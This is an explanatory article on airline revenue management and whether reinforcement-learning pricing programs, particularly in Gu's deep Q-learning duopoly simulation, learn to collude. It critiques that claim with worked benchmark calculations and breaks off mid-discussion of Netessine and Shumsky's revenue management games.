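# Deep Q-learning in airline duopoly pricing: do the programs split monopoly profits, and what follows for competition policy?

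## How do airlines price seats, and what would it mean for their pricing programs to collude?

An airline sells a fixed number of seats on a flight that leaves on a fixed date, and it changes the fares on offer as that date approaches. The industry calls this revenue management. Since the 1980s, computers have done most of the routine work by following rules that people wrote. Researchers now also experiment with programs that learn their own rules by trial and error. If two rival airlines let such programs set their fares, do fares end up at the competitive level, or closer to what a single owner of both airlines would charge?

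Simulations of airline pricing programs have produced conflicting results. Gu (2023), in *Can Dynamic Pricing Algorithm Facilitate Tacit Collusion?*, reported that two simulated airlines split the monopoly profit equally when they used deep Q-learning, a method in which a neural network estimates the future revenue from each possible action. In other simulations, profit rose only modestly above the competitive level, or revenue fell. Interpreting these results requires knowing how airlines decide which fares to sell and what economists mean by a collusive outcome.

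### Seats that expire

Most of the cost of a flight (aircraft, crew, fuel) is the same whether the plane leaves full or half empty, so one more passenger costs the airline almost nothing. A seat still empty at departure earns nothing, so the airline has reason to sell cheaply. But some travellers would pay several times the cheapest fare, and they tend to book late. Holidaymakers plan months ahead and shop on price, while business travellers often learn of a trip shortly before it and pay what the seat costs. If the airline fills the plane with the first people to ask, it will have no seats left for those who would pay more. Bookings open 180 to 360 days before departure, so for much of a year the airline has to choose between selling a seat cheaply now and holding it for someone who may pay more later.

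In *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings* (1972, reprinted 2005), written while he worked at BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, Littlewood stated the modern aim of maximising a flight's revenue rather than its number of passengers. This became standard practice after the United States freed its airlines to set their own fares in 1978. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) describes how American Airlines responded to PeopleExpress, a new carrier that began flying in 1981 with fares 50% to 70% below those of the major airlines. American could afford to match those fares on seats that would otherwise fly empty, provided its business customers did not switch to them. So it attached conditions to the discounts (purchase 30 days ahead, no refund, a stay of at least seven days) and capped the number of discount seats on each flight. From January 1985,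 a computer system called DINAMO set each flight's cap. PeopleExpress went from a record profit in 1984 to a loss of more than $160 million in 1986, and its owners sold it that year.

American built its tool to compete with other airlines, and the way it worked still matters. Most airlines publish a list of fares, leave it unchanged for a while, and decide each day how many seats to sell at each fare. (Low-cost carriers more often change the price itself.) An airline can therefore raise the average fare on a flight by closing the cheap seats sooner, without changing any published price. Two airlines that stopped competing could raise average fares the same way.

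A fare class is a block of seats sold at one price, which the airline can open or close. Seats in different classes are in the same cabin and differ only in price and conditions. In a teaching example from Belobaba's 2008 MIT lecture *Airline Revenue Management*, a $400 ticket has no conditions, a $200 ticket requires purchase seven days ahead, and the $150 and $100 tickets also require a Saturday night away. The Saturday night requirement is the most effective at keeping business travellers out of the cheaper classes, though some still book them.

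Airlines normally nest the limits on their fare classes. In van Ryzin and Talluri's example of 30 seats and three classes, the airline sells at most 8 seats in the cheapest class and at most 18 in the two cheaper classes together, but a customer in the most expensive class can buy any of the 30. Nesting prevents the airline from turning away a full-fare customer while cheaper seats are still on sale.

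Airlines overbook, meaning they accept more bookings than they have seats, because some passengers never turn up. Belobaba put average no-show rates on US domestic flights at 10% to 15% of final bookings. Each extra booking makes an empty seat less likely and a passenger left at the gate more likely, so the airline sets its booking limit where their combined expected cost is lowest. In Gu's simulation, which follows US compensation rules, an airline pays up to $775 for each passenger it leaves at the gate.

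### Littlewood's rule, and EMSR-b

How many seats should an airline keep back for business customers who have not yet called? Littlewood answered this for two fares. Say business customers pay $240, leisure customers pay $80, and all the leisure customers ask first. One of them asks for a seat when x seats remain. If the airline sells, it has $80 for certain. If it refuses, it will sell that xth seat for $240 only if at least x business customers later appear. Selling is therefore right when

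80 ≥ 240 × (chance that at least x business customers appear)

and the airline should hold the seat for as long as that chance exceeds 80/240, or one third.

Suppose the plane has 100 seats and business demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 40 customers and a standard deviation of 10. The chance of selling a 44th business seat is about 34%, so holding that seat is worth roughly $83, more than the $80 leisure fare. The 45th has a chance of about 31% and is worth only $74. The airline therefore holds 44 seats and sells at most 56 to leisure customers. It holds more seats than the number of business customers it expects because losing a $240 sale costs more than leaving empty a seat it could have sold for $80. If the leisure fare were $160, a held seat would need at least a two-thirds chance of selling, and the airline would hold only 35.

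Real flights have many fare classes. Belobaba's EMSR-b ("expected marginal seat revenue, version b") extends Littlewood's rule to all of them. To decide how many seats to hold back from a given class, the airline treats all the more expensive classes as one. It adds up their forecast demand, averages their fares, weighted by that demand, and applies Littlewood's rule as if there were only two classes.

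In an example from Belobaba's lecture, a flight has fare classes at $1,000, $700, $500 and $350, with expected demand of 10, 15, 20 and 30 seats. The airline holds a seat for the $1,000 class instead of selling it for $700 as long as the chance of selling it at the higher fare is at least 700/1,000, which comes to 8 seats. It then pools the top two classes, which have 25 expected customers paying an average of $820. It holds a seat for this group instead of selling it for $500 as long as the chance of selling it to the group is at least 500/820, or 0.61, which comes to 23 seats for the two classes together.

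It repeats the calculation as bookings come in. In another of Belobaba's examples, a plane with 135 seats starts with up to 40 of them on sale at $140. By the time 72 seats are booked, the $220 class has sold faster than forecast, so the new calculation reserves all 63 remaining seats for the more expensive classes and the $140 fare is withdrawn. When a fare disappears overnight, a recalculation like this is usually the reason.

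EMSR-b is a good approximation. According to van Ryzin and Talluri, Belobaba found that it came within 0.5% of the best attainable revenue, although a comparison with an earlier version on Lufthansa data gave more mixed results. Its weakness for present purposes is that it leaves out rivals. The formula uses only the airline's own fares, seats and demand forecast. If a competitor opens a cheap class on the same route, the airline finds out when its bookings fall short.

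### The two benchmarks and the collusion index

When a second airline serves the route, each airline's best policy depends on what the other does. To tell whether the two are colluding, we need to know what they would earn if they competed and what they would earn if they acted as a single firm. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2024) defines both for sellers with limited seats and a departure date.

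An airline's pricing policy is a full plan for which fare to charge at each point in the booking period, given the seats left on both planes and the latest prices. The competitive benchmark is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies such that neither airline can raise its own expected profit over the whole booking period by changing its policy alone. The joint-monopoly benchmark is the pair of policies that maximises the two airlines' combined expected profit over the same period. A single high fare a week before departure is weak evidence of collusion, because a competitive airline that is nearly full would charge it too.

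Competitive profit need not be small. Where customers see some difference between two sellers, each can charge more than cost without losing all its customers. If demand far exceeds the seats on both planes, even airlines that compete hard will fill them at high fares, and competitive profit will be close to monopoly profit.

The collusion index places an observed profit between the two:

index = (profit − competitive profit) ÷ (joint-monopoly profit − competitive profit)

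An index of 0 means the airlines earned what they would under competition, and 1 means that together they earned what a monopolist would. Suppose each airline would make $100,000 under competition and $140,000 as its half of the monopoly profit. If each makes $120,000, the index is 20,000/40,000, or 0.5. The index can also be negative, which means the airlines earned less than they would under competition.

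The same index value can represent different percentage rises in profit. In the example, 0.5 means 20% more profit, but if the joint monopoly had been worth only $104,000 to each airline, it would mean 2% more. Some researchers compute the index from prices instead of profits, which gives different numbers for the same market. Both versions measure only the airlines' final outcome, not how they reached it.

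### Why a rival might not undercut

In explicit collusion, firms agree to keep prices high, whether in a meeting, a message or a contract. Competition law usually bans this. Firms can also collude tacitly, without agreeing or communicating, when each keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate if it cuts. Enforcers mostly leave tacit collusion alone, and *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a study for the European Commission, points out that it may not count as collusion in the legal sense.

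Retaliation only works between firms that compete repeatedly. Ivaldi and colleagues set out the standard argument with two firms selling the same product at the same cost. Suppose two airlines together make $100,000 a month in profit at the monopoly fare and split it evenly. If one cuts its fare slightly, it takes every customer and makes the whole $100,000 that month. From the next month on, its rival charges no more than cost, and neither makes a profit again.

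Whether the cut is worth it depends on how much the airline cares about later months. Economists express this with a discount factor, δ, the value today of one dollar received a period from now. Keeping the fare up is worth

50,000 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 50,000 ÷ (1 − δ)

and cutting it is worth 100,000. So the airline holds its fare if δ is at least 1/2. With δ at 0.9, patience is worth $500,000 against $100,000 for the cut, and no sensible airline would undercut. With δ at 0.4, patience is worth about $83,000 and the high fare collapses.

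Collusion is harder to sustain with more firms, because each has a smaller share to protect and more customers to gain by undercutting the others. With n firms, the discount factor δ must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 2/3 for three firms.

Ivaldi and colleagues add two conditions that the simple example leaves out. The punishment must cost the cheat more than it gained, and the punisher must still want to carry it out when the time comes, even though a price war hurts both sides. Even when both conditions hold, the theory shows only that high prices *can* last, and gives little indication of whether firms will reach them without talking. Economists have generally thought this difficult for human managers. A program that can play the same pricing game hundreds of thousands of times might do better, which is why the question came up again with learning software.

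Airlines fit the model imperfectly. In the model, the threat of later punishment keeps a firm from undercutting its rival, but each flight has a last day of sale, so the threat weakens as departure nears.

### The 2020 experiment

The modern debate starts with *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), in which Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues tested whether pricing programs would learn to threaten punishment for price cuts as well as to charge high prices. Computer scientists had already seen learning programs hold output down and prices up, but in a 2008 study by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak, the effect was even stronger when the programs had no memory and so could not punish a rival. That looks more like a failure to learn than like collusion. Revenue management systems can fail in a similar way. If a system ignores competitors when it estimates demand, it can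 underestimate how many customers a high price drives away, and two such systems may both raise their prices by mistake.

They used plain Q-learning, the predecessor of deep Q-learning. The program keeps a table with one entry for every combination of situation and action. Each entry is an estimate of the current and future profit from taking that action in that situation. After each round, the program adds the profit it just earned to the discounted value of the best entry for the new situation, then moves the entry it used part of the way towards that sum. It picks prices at random at first and relies increasingly on the table over time.

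Two such programs sold competing products over repeated rounds with no fixed end. In each round, each program chose one of 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price, and based its choice only on the two prices from the previous round. Each program's table therefore had 3,375 entries, one for each of the 15 prices after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The discount factor was 0.95. A session ended when neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds, and the researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each setting. The programs were not instructed to cooperate and could not send each other messages.

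Prices settled well above the competitive level. Across 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, the average collusion index ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, and it was 0.85 in the case studied most closely. It fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Lowering the discount factor to 0.35 reduced the index to 0.16, much of which could come from rounding to the 15 available prices. Programs without memory also made only a small gain. Both results are what the theory of retaliation predicts, and they count against the idea that the programs had failed to learn.

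In their best-known test, Calvano and colleagues waited until a pair of programs had settled, then forced one to cut its price for a single round to whatever would earn it the most in that round. After that, the program set its own price again. The rival cut its price in the next round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, still above the competitive price of roughly 1.47. Both prices usually returned to their earlier levels within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lowered the discounted profit of the program that made it, typically by 3% to 4%. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish a price cut and then return to higher prices.

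The finding of high prices in this game has held up well since, but the explanation that the threat of punishment sustains them has held up less well. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs in the same market and saw the same pattern, with the forced cut losing money in 92% of pairs. But when they froze the programs and forced one to *raise* its price, the rival's price fell in much the same way in 960 of the 1,024 pairs. They also calculated the most profitable way to depart from the settled prices over any number of rounds, instead of testing a single cut, and found that it raised profit by 17.5% on average. Because deviating can be that profitable, the threat of punishment is not what keeps prices high. In their account, the programs stay at high prices because they never try the profitable deviation.

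Calvano and colleagues, however, found that after a small forced cut both programs went below the cut price before recovering, which would be odd if they were merely drifting back to their usual prices. They also counted about half of their sessions as true equilibria, in which neither program could profit by deviating. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that count, and they trained most of their pairs on a somewhat different schedule. Still, the forced-cut test now looks too weak to settle the matter alone, because it checks only one of very many possible deviations and a pair can pass it without having learned anything that deserves to be called a threat.

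Two further limits apply to airlines. First, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds to settle in a typical setting, which would take years even if prices changed every few minutes. A firm could train its program in a simulator beforehand, but what the program learns transfers poorly to new rivals. When Calvano and colleagues paired each trained program with one it had not trained against, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, and recovered only as the new pair kept learning. Second, there is little evidence that firms set prices with Q-learning, according to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025).

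The market in the experiment also differed greatly from the market for a flight. Its sellers could serve any number of customers, conditions were the same in every round, and sales had no final day. An airline's program has to learn how seats run out and how customers change as departure approaches, and a table with 3,375 entries is far too small for that.

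## How does a deep Q-learning program learn to sell a flight?

Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can estimate values for far more situations than a table could list. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such programs on seven video games, giving them only the screen image, the score and the list of possible moves. The programs beat all earlier methods on six of the games and a human expert on three. Gu applied the method to the much smaller problem of when to sell the cheap seats on one flight.

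### The simulated flight

Gu's first experiment has one airline, one route and a plane with 100 seats. Bookings open 180 days before departure. The fares are fixed at $80 for leisure customers and $240 for business customers, as in the Littlewood example above. At each of ten decision points, the airline sells either business seats only or both classes, so the program only has to learn when to sell the $80 seats.

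Customers arrive at random. A normal route averages 40 business and 90 leisure customers, a business route 60 and 70, and a pleasure route 20 and 110, so each type of route averages 130 customers for 100 seats. In Gu's arrival curves, the average leisure request comes about 108 days before departure and the average business request about 12 days before, with about 80% of business customers arriving in the last 18 days.

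Every customer can afford the fare for their own class and never buys the other. These assumptions favor the airline. When Gu let business customers buy $80 tickets whenever they were on sale, revenue fell by about 5%.

Up to 10% of customers cancel, depending on the version of the experiment, so the airline gains by overbooking a little. If too many passengers turn up, it bumps leisure passengers first and pays each of them $160, twice the fare. A bumped business passenger costs it $775, the maximum compensation until the Department of Transportation's *Periodic Revisions to Denied Boarding Compensation and Domestic Baggage Liability Limits* (2024) raised the cap to $1,075.

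On an average flight on the normal route, with no cancellations, an airline with perfect foresight would carry all 40 business customers and fill the other 60 seats at $80, earning $14,400. If it never sold a leisure ticket, it would earn $9,600, or 67% of that maximum. If it always kept both classes open, it would sell 130 tickets, bump 30 leisure passengers and earn $12,000, or 83% of the maximum, assuming it kept the bumped passengers' fares. A program must earn clearly more than 83% to show that it has learned revenue management.

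### Learning from one decision

Reinforcement learning describes a problem in terms of states, actions and rewards. The state is the information the program receives before it acts, which here is the number of business bookings so far, the number of leisure bookings so far, and the time left. The action is one of the two options above. The reward is the money that comes in before the next decision point, minus any compensation for bumped passengers at departure.

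The immediate reward is a poor guide to the right action, because opening the leisure class nearly always brings in more money now. The program must also consider how the action affects revenue for the rest of the booking period. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the revenue the airline can expect from that point until departure if it takes the action now and the best available actions afterwards. With correct Q-values, the program only has to choose the action with the higher value in each state.

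Correct Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the state that follows. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in that next state, and γ is the discount factor, written δ in the previous section. The equation splits the value of an action into the money it brings in now and the value of the best that can follow. Littlewood's rule makes the same trade-off between a sale today and a better one later, but it needs a demand forecast to do so. Q-learning estimates the values from experience, with the same update that the programs in the 2020 experiment used:

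new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best next estimate − old estimate)

The learning rate α sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Suppose the program estimates that opening both classes in some state is worth $5,000. It opens both, and five leisure customers book, for a reward of $400. In the next state, the better of the two actions has an estimated value of $4,900. Without discounting, this experience implies a value of $400 + $4,900 = $5,300, which is $300 above the old estimate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program adds a tenth of the difference, so the new estimate is $5,030. The program moves the estimate only part of the way because the five bookings may have been luck, and on another flight two customers might book in the same state.

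The $4,900 in this calculation is an estimate and may be wrong. The program gets reliable information at departure, when there are no future rewards to estimate and it updates towards the actual reward alone. If the plane is oversold by ten leisure passengers, the $1,600 cost first lowers the estimate for the last decision. On later flights, the program uses that lower estimate to update the one for the decision before it, and so on. It takes many flights for the cost to reach the estimates for the early decisions that oversold the plane.

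Gu set the discount factor at 0.995 per decision, so a dollar earned at the tenth decision counts for about 96 cents at the first.

The program also has to try actions that currently look worse, because its estimates for them may be too low. The usual method, called ε-greedy, takes a random action with probability ε and the action with the highest estimate otherwise. Gu lowered ε steadily from 1, where every choice is random, to 0.01 by the end of training. Too little exploration can leave a program stuck with a poor strategy, as may have happened in the 2020 experiment. The random actions do not distort the value estimates, because the update always uses the highest estimate for the next step, whatever action the program then takes.

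A Q-learning program that stores its values in a table provably reaches the correct ones if it keeps trying every action in every state and the market itself does not change.

### From a table to a network

A table for Gu's single flight would be large but possible. Allowing for up to 120 bookings, there are 7,381 combinations of business and leisure bookings. With ten decision points and two actions, that makes about 148,000 entries. Filling them in would be the main difficulty, because training on 30,000 simulated flights produces only 300,000 decisions. The program would visit each entry about twice on average, and many of them never. It also could not apply what it learned with 41 business bookings to a flight with 42. Adding a second airline's bookings to the state would make the table several hundred times larger.

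Gu's network takes the three numbers that describe the state, passes them through three layers of 128 simple units, and produces two numbers, the estimated Q-values of the two actions. It has about 34,000 adjustable weights. Training changes these weights to reduce a loss, the squared gap between the estimate and the value that the latest experience points to:

loss = (reward + γ × best next estimate − current estimate)²

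In the worked example the gap is $300, so the loss is 90,000. The network has no single entry to correct, so training adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that shrinks the gap. This also changes the estimates for similar states, so the network can give sensible values for flights it was not trained on. But training can go wrong because an update that improves one estimate may spoil others.

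### Keeping the training stable

Deep Q-learning programs commonly use two techniques to prevent this. The first is experience replay. The program stores each decision as a record of the state, action, reward and next state, and trains on random samples of these records instead of only on the latest one. Gu's program kept the last 20,000 records, or about 2,000 flights, and drew at least 4,000 for each update.

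Mnih and colleagues gave three reasons for replay. The program can learn from each record many times. Random samples also avoid long runs of nearly identical situations, which make learning inefficient. The third reason is a feedback loop: a program's current policy determines what data it collects next. If it comes to favour closing the leisure class, almost all its new data will be about flights with that class closed, and its estimates for the alternative can drift without correction. Older records dampen the loop. (When a rival is also learning, they describe how the rival used to behave, so replay can also affect whether programs collude.)

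The second technique is the target network, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a delayed copy of the main network that changes only periodically or slowly. The program uses this copy to calculate the target, because otherwise each update to the main network could also move the target. In the worked example, the program raises an estimate of $5,000 towards a target of $5,300. Because the next state resembles the current one, the same adjustment might raise the next state's estimate from $4,900 to $4,925, which would move the target to $5,325. Gu's program updated its main network five times for each update of the copy.

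Deep Q-learning can work without a replay store or a target network. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) proves that rescaling the signals inside the network can make this kind of learning converge without either. It also presents a working version of Q-learning that uses neither and collects its data from many simulations running in parallel.

The guarantees for networks are still weaker than those for tables. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2023 proof that the estimates converge on the correct values under certain conditions, with an error that halves each time the replay store grows fourfold. One condition is that the network can represent the correct values, which an airline could not check without already knowing them. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, warns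 that these programs are sensitive to their settings and starting values, and can settle on a poor policy without any sign of a problem. A program's own estimates are therefore weak evidence that it has learned well, so an outside benchmark is needed.

### How much revenue the program earned

Gu's benchmark, which no real method can reach, is the revenue an airline could earn on each simulated flight if it knew every arrival and cancellation in advance. The program started with no information about how many customers of each type would arrive, when they would arrive or how often they would cancel. After training on tens of thousands of flights, it earned 96% to 98% of the benchmark on all three kinds of route.

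The program at first learned to sell too many seats. Its load factor (passengers as a share of seats) rose from about 70% to 115% early in training, then settled at 102% to 105%. It probably oversold because fares come in at once, while the bill for bumped passengers arrives at departure and takes many flights to affect its estimates for early decisions.

Gu then compared the program with EMSR-b on 500 test flights per route with 5% cancellations. EMSR-b received one of three forecasts. The first gave the exact number of business and leisure customers on each flight. The second had the right total but counted 10% of the business customers as leisure customers. The third made the same mistake and used average demand rather than demand on each flight. The table gives revenue as a share of the perfect-foresight benchmark.

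| Expected customers (business / leisure) | Deep Q-learning | EMSR-b, exact forecast | EMSR-b, right total, too few business | EMSR-b, averages only, too few business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 90 | 96.7% | 97.0% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| 60 / 70 | 97.0% | 96.9% | 94.1% | 88.5% |
| 20 / 110 | 96.9% | 97.0% | 89.4% | 92.0% |

EMSR-b did as well as the program when given an exact forecast. The program matched it from experience alone, which is impressive because no airline has such a forecast. But EMSR-b may not have allowed for cancellations. Its planes left 93% to 96% full, about what one would expect if it sold 100 tickets and 5% were cancelled, while the program's planes were slightly overfull. A version of EMSR-b that allowed for cancellations might have beaten the program.

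With the second forecast, EMSR-b earned about 5 percentage points less than the program on average, or roughly $700 on a flight worth $14,400. With the third, the gap was about 6 points. Gu takes this as evidence that deep Q-learning adapts better. But the program had trained for tens of thousands of flights on the same demand it was tested on, while nobody corrected the EMSR-b forecast, as real airlines would. Gu also left out the most realistic case, an airline that gets the averages right but cannot predict each flight. Replacing exact totals with averages lowered EMSR-b's earnings by only about one point overall, and raised them on the pleasure route. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from the 10% error that Gu added. An airline with good forecasts would probably gain much less by switching.

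An earlier experiment supports the main finding. In *Autonomous Airline Revenue Management*, Shihab, Logemann and colleagues (2019) trained a deep Q-learning program to accept or refuse each booking request for an 80-seat flight with three fares. The program earned about 55% of the revenue possible with perfect foresight at the start of training, and more than 93% by the end in most tests. The worst result was just under 90%, on a route with mostly high-fare customers and 20% cancellations, where the plane left with 18% of its seats empty. Performance depended heavily on the network's settings, and when bumping passengers was cheap, the program tended to accept nearly everyone and so earned less.

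Wrong assumptions about customers can still reduce what a learning program earns, much as a wrong forecast can with EMSR-b. Shen and Jaillet (2026), in *Choice-Model-Assisted Q-learning for Delayed-Feedback Revenue Management*, built a hotel simulator from 61,619 bookings, in which guests may cancel or change a booking up to 14 days after making it. One deep Q-learning program waited for those outcomes before it learned from a booking. Another used a statistical model of customer behaviour to predict them and learned at once. In a stable market the two did equally well. When demand shifted in ways the model could handle, the second program earned significantly more than the first in 5 of 10 scenarios, by up to 12.4%. When customers' behaviour violated the model's assumptions, it earned 1.4% to 2.6% less.

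Training in a simulator also avoids the wait for enough real departures. A daily flight would take 82 years to produce 30,000 departures, and Bondoux, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) warn in *Reinforcement learning applied to airline revenue management* that a real system might need a booking history with millions of departures.

Later research on single sellers has tackled much larger problems. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes* (2026) used a related method to price a simulated network of flights with about 59 trillion possible states. Its program earned 7.9% more than a benchmark that used prices fixed in advance. There is now little doubt that a program can learn to sell one airline's flights, at least in simulation.

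None of these programs faced a rival that was also learning. Their customers followed fixed patterns, so an action taken in a given state had the same average result throughout training, as Q-learning's guarantee requires. If a second airline is also learning, the value of keeping the $80 seats open changes whenever the rival changes its policy, and estimates from last month's flights may no longer hold. Gu's two-airline experiment avoids this problem by having a single program choose for both airlines.

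## Did two deep Q-learning airlines learn to split the monopoly profit?

In Gu's two-airline experiment, each airline earned about 96% of half the revenue that a single airline with perfect foresight could have made from the same customers. The simulation has no flying costs, so revenue after compensation for bumped passengers is also profit. Gu calls this "direct evidence" that two airlines can collude and earn monopoly profits. The revenue figures support the claim about profits but are hardly evidence of collusion, because one program made both airlines' decisions, neither airline could change a fare, and two airlines competing as hard as the rules allowed would probably have earned about as much.

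### One program, two planes

Gu kept the customers, the fixed fares and the two possible actions from the single-airline experiment, but replaced the 100-seat plane with two 50-seat planes, one per airline.

Customers now choose between airlines. If only one airline is selling $80 tickets, a leisure customer books with it, and if neither is, the customer leaves the market. When both airlines sell the class a customer wants, the customer picks at random, with odds that depend on the network's estimate of what each airline can still earn. This rule is odd because no traveller knows that estimate. An airline with more empty seats can usually still earn more, so the rule tends to send customers to the emptier plane and keep the two airlines' bookings close together.

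The state has five numbers: the airline's own business and leisure bookings, its rival's business and leisure bookings, and the time left. The second airline's state has the same numbers with the two pairs swapped. A single network takes either version as input and outputs two Q-values, one for each action available to that airline. The central controller runs the network once for each airline and picks the action with the higher Q-value.

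At every decision point, each airline adds one record to a shared replay store, and the network trains on records from both. Because the two airlines use the same weights, they always make the same choice when they face mirror-image situations, except when one of them is exploring at random.

In most earlier studies, each pricing program pursued its own profit. Gu instead used a cooperative setting, and writes that the controller lets the airlines coordinate "as one decision maker". This makes learning easier but builds in much of the coordination that a study of collusion should test for.

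### What the airlines earned

The program needed about 50,000 simulated flights to settle. It first sold tickets for about 120% of the seats, then reduced this to between 100% and 105%. Gu reports that the airlines reached 96% to 98% of the benchmark on all three kinds of route, about the same as the single airline.

Gu also varied the main market, which averages 40 business and 90 leisure customers. In one test, the average leisure customer booked about 69 days before departure instead of 108. In another, the average business customer booked 18 days ahead instead of 12. The table gives revenue as a share of the perfect-foresight benchmark, and tickets sold as a share of seats.

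| Version of the main market | Single airline | Airline 1 | Airline 2 | Load, single airline | Load, two airlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5% cancellations | 96.7% | 95.7% | 95.5% | 103% | 103–104% |
| Leisure customers book later | 96.5% | 95.8% | 95.2% | 102% | 103% |
| Business customers book earlier | 96.8% | 96.0% | 95.8% | 102% | 102–103% |
| No cancellations | 96.9% | 95.2% | 94.9% | 103% | 110% |
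| 10% cancellations | 96.5% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 103% | 108% |

With three airlines of 33 seats each, every airline earned about 95% of its third of the benchmark.

These results are well above the 83% that an airline would earn by always keeping both classes open. In the standard case, the two airlines together fall about one percentage point short of the single airline, or roughly $160 on an average day's flights. This gap may arise without competition, because demand is harder to predict, relative to its size, when chance divides it between two planes. Each small plane receives about 20 business customers, give or take 4.5, while the large plane receives 40, give or take 6.3.

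The programs show a clearer weakness in the version without cancellations, a market they had not fully learned. The two airlines sold about 55 tickets for every 50 seats, although nobody cancelled. Each surplus leisure passenger pays $80 and then receives $160 at the gate, so five of them cost the airline about $400, roughly its whole shortfall from the benchmark. Gu suggests that the programs overbook because they cannot predict which airline customers will choose.

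The airlines' equal earnings are weak evidence of anything, because the two had the same plane, customers and network. Over many flights, they would earn about the same whether they priced well or badly.

### Whose revenue did the program maximise?

Gu's description of the reward is ambiguous, and the meaning of the result depends on how one reads it. Gu writes in the description of the method that the airlines "share a common reward function". But Gu writes in the description of the training that each replay record holds one airline's action and the reward that airline received, and that random customer choice can give the two airlines different rewards.

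If the common reward is the two airlines' combined revenue, the program acts as a single firm with two planes. It has no rival to cooperate with, and it earns close to the monopoly profit for the same reason the single airline did. Regulators would learn only that a merged airline can manage two planes at once.

Suppose instead that "common" means only that the same formula applies to both airlines, each on its own sales. The program then raises its estimate for an action when the airline that took it earned more, whatever happened to the other airline. In effect, the program plays against a copy of itself. If training converges properly, neither copy can earn more by switching to another action while its rival does not change its behavior. This is nearly the definition of the competitive benchmark, so revenue close to the monopoly level would be surprising only if competing airlines would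 have earned much less.

The second reading fits the training records better, and it fits a network that values each airline's actions separately rather than the four joint choices. It makes the experiment more interesting, but the airlines are still not two independent firms. Each learns from the other's decisions and revenue as if they were its own, and neither ever faces a rival with a different strategy. The programs in the 2020 experiment lost most of their gains when Calvano and colleagues paired them with partners they had not trained against, and Gu does not test such a pairing.

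### Would competing airlines have earned less?

Gu does not calculate what competing airlines would earn. For an average flight, without randomness or cancellations, one can do it by hand.

With 40 business and 90 leisure customers, a single owner of both planes would earn the same $14,400 as an airline with one 100-seat plane. Split evenly, each airline carries 20 business and 30 leisure passengers:

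20 × $240 + 30 × $80 = $7,200

Now let one airline depart from this plan while its rival keeps to it. If it sells one more leisure ticket, it has room for only 19 business customers:

19 × $240 + 31 × $80 = $7,040

Gu's rules actually let it overbook, take the 20th business customer as well and pay a leisure passenger $160 to stay behind. That brings in $7,120, still less than $7,200. If the airline instead holds back one more seat, it finds no extra business customer to fill it:

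20 × $240 + 29 × $80 = $7,120

An airline loses more money if it makes bigger changes to its plan. Since neither airline can gain by changing its plan alone, the equal split of the monopoly profit is also a competitive outcome, and it is the only one. Neither airline would choose to carry more than 30 leisure passengers, because it would be giving up $240 sales for $80 ones. Both therefore have room for all their business customers, so none of those customers needs to switch, and an airline with fewer than 30 leisure passengers is leaving seats empty that it could sell for $80.

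The two benchmarks are also equal on the other routes. Under either one, each airline earns $8,800 on the business route and $5,600 on the pleasure route. The collusion index is therefore zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

The reason is that Gu's airlines cannot do the thing that normally makes collusion hard to sustain, which is to undercut each other. Suppose one of them could charge business customers $239, and they all bought the cheaper ticket. It would carry all 40 of them and fill its last 10 seats at $80:

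40 × $239 + 10 × $80 = $10,360

That is 44% more than $7,200, and its rival would be left with 50 leisure passengers and $4,000. If two programs could make that cut but learned not to, the result would need an explanation.

The airlines also cannot raise fares, as a cartel usually wants to do. Gu's leisure customers will pay up to $100 and the business customers up to $300. A monopolist free to set fares could charge those amounts and earn $18,000 from the average flight, a quarter more than the $14,400 that counts as monopoly revenue in the experiment.

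Gu concedes much of this in the paper's conclusion, acknowledging that fixing each airline's capacity removes the incentive to deviate from the collusive outcome, and that antitrust practitioners would need a model of what happens under full competition. These concessions are hard to reconcile with the claim of direct evidence. Tacit collusion requires firms to resist a temptation to deviate, and on the average flight there is none. A rival would also have almost no way to punish deviation, since it cannot cut fares and there are more than enough leisure customers to fill both planes.

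More generally, full planes reduce the incentive to collude. In a 2026 paper summarised by the blog Managerial Econ (2026), Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol find that as occupancy rises, firms have less room for customers who leave a rival. This makes the firms poorer substitutes for one another, so they gain less from collusion.

### Fixed fares and random demand

Assuming fixed fares is a defensible way to study part of the airline business. *Revenue Management Games* (Netessine and Shumsky, 2001) begins with two flights from Rochester to Chicago in May 2003, one by American at 6:00 and one by United at 6:10. Both airlines charged $266 for a ticket bought 14 days ahead and $315 for one bought seven days ahead. With their fares matched, each airline still had to decide how many seats to sell at each fare. A customer who found American's cheap seats sold out would probably try United, so each airline's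 decision affected the other's sales.

Netessine and Shumsky calculated both benchmarks for a game of this kind, with two airlines, two fare classes and random demand. Each airline sets a limit on its cheap seats before sales begin. Customers turned away by one airline try the other, and high-fare customers arrive after low-fare ones.

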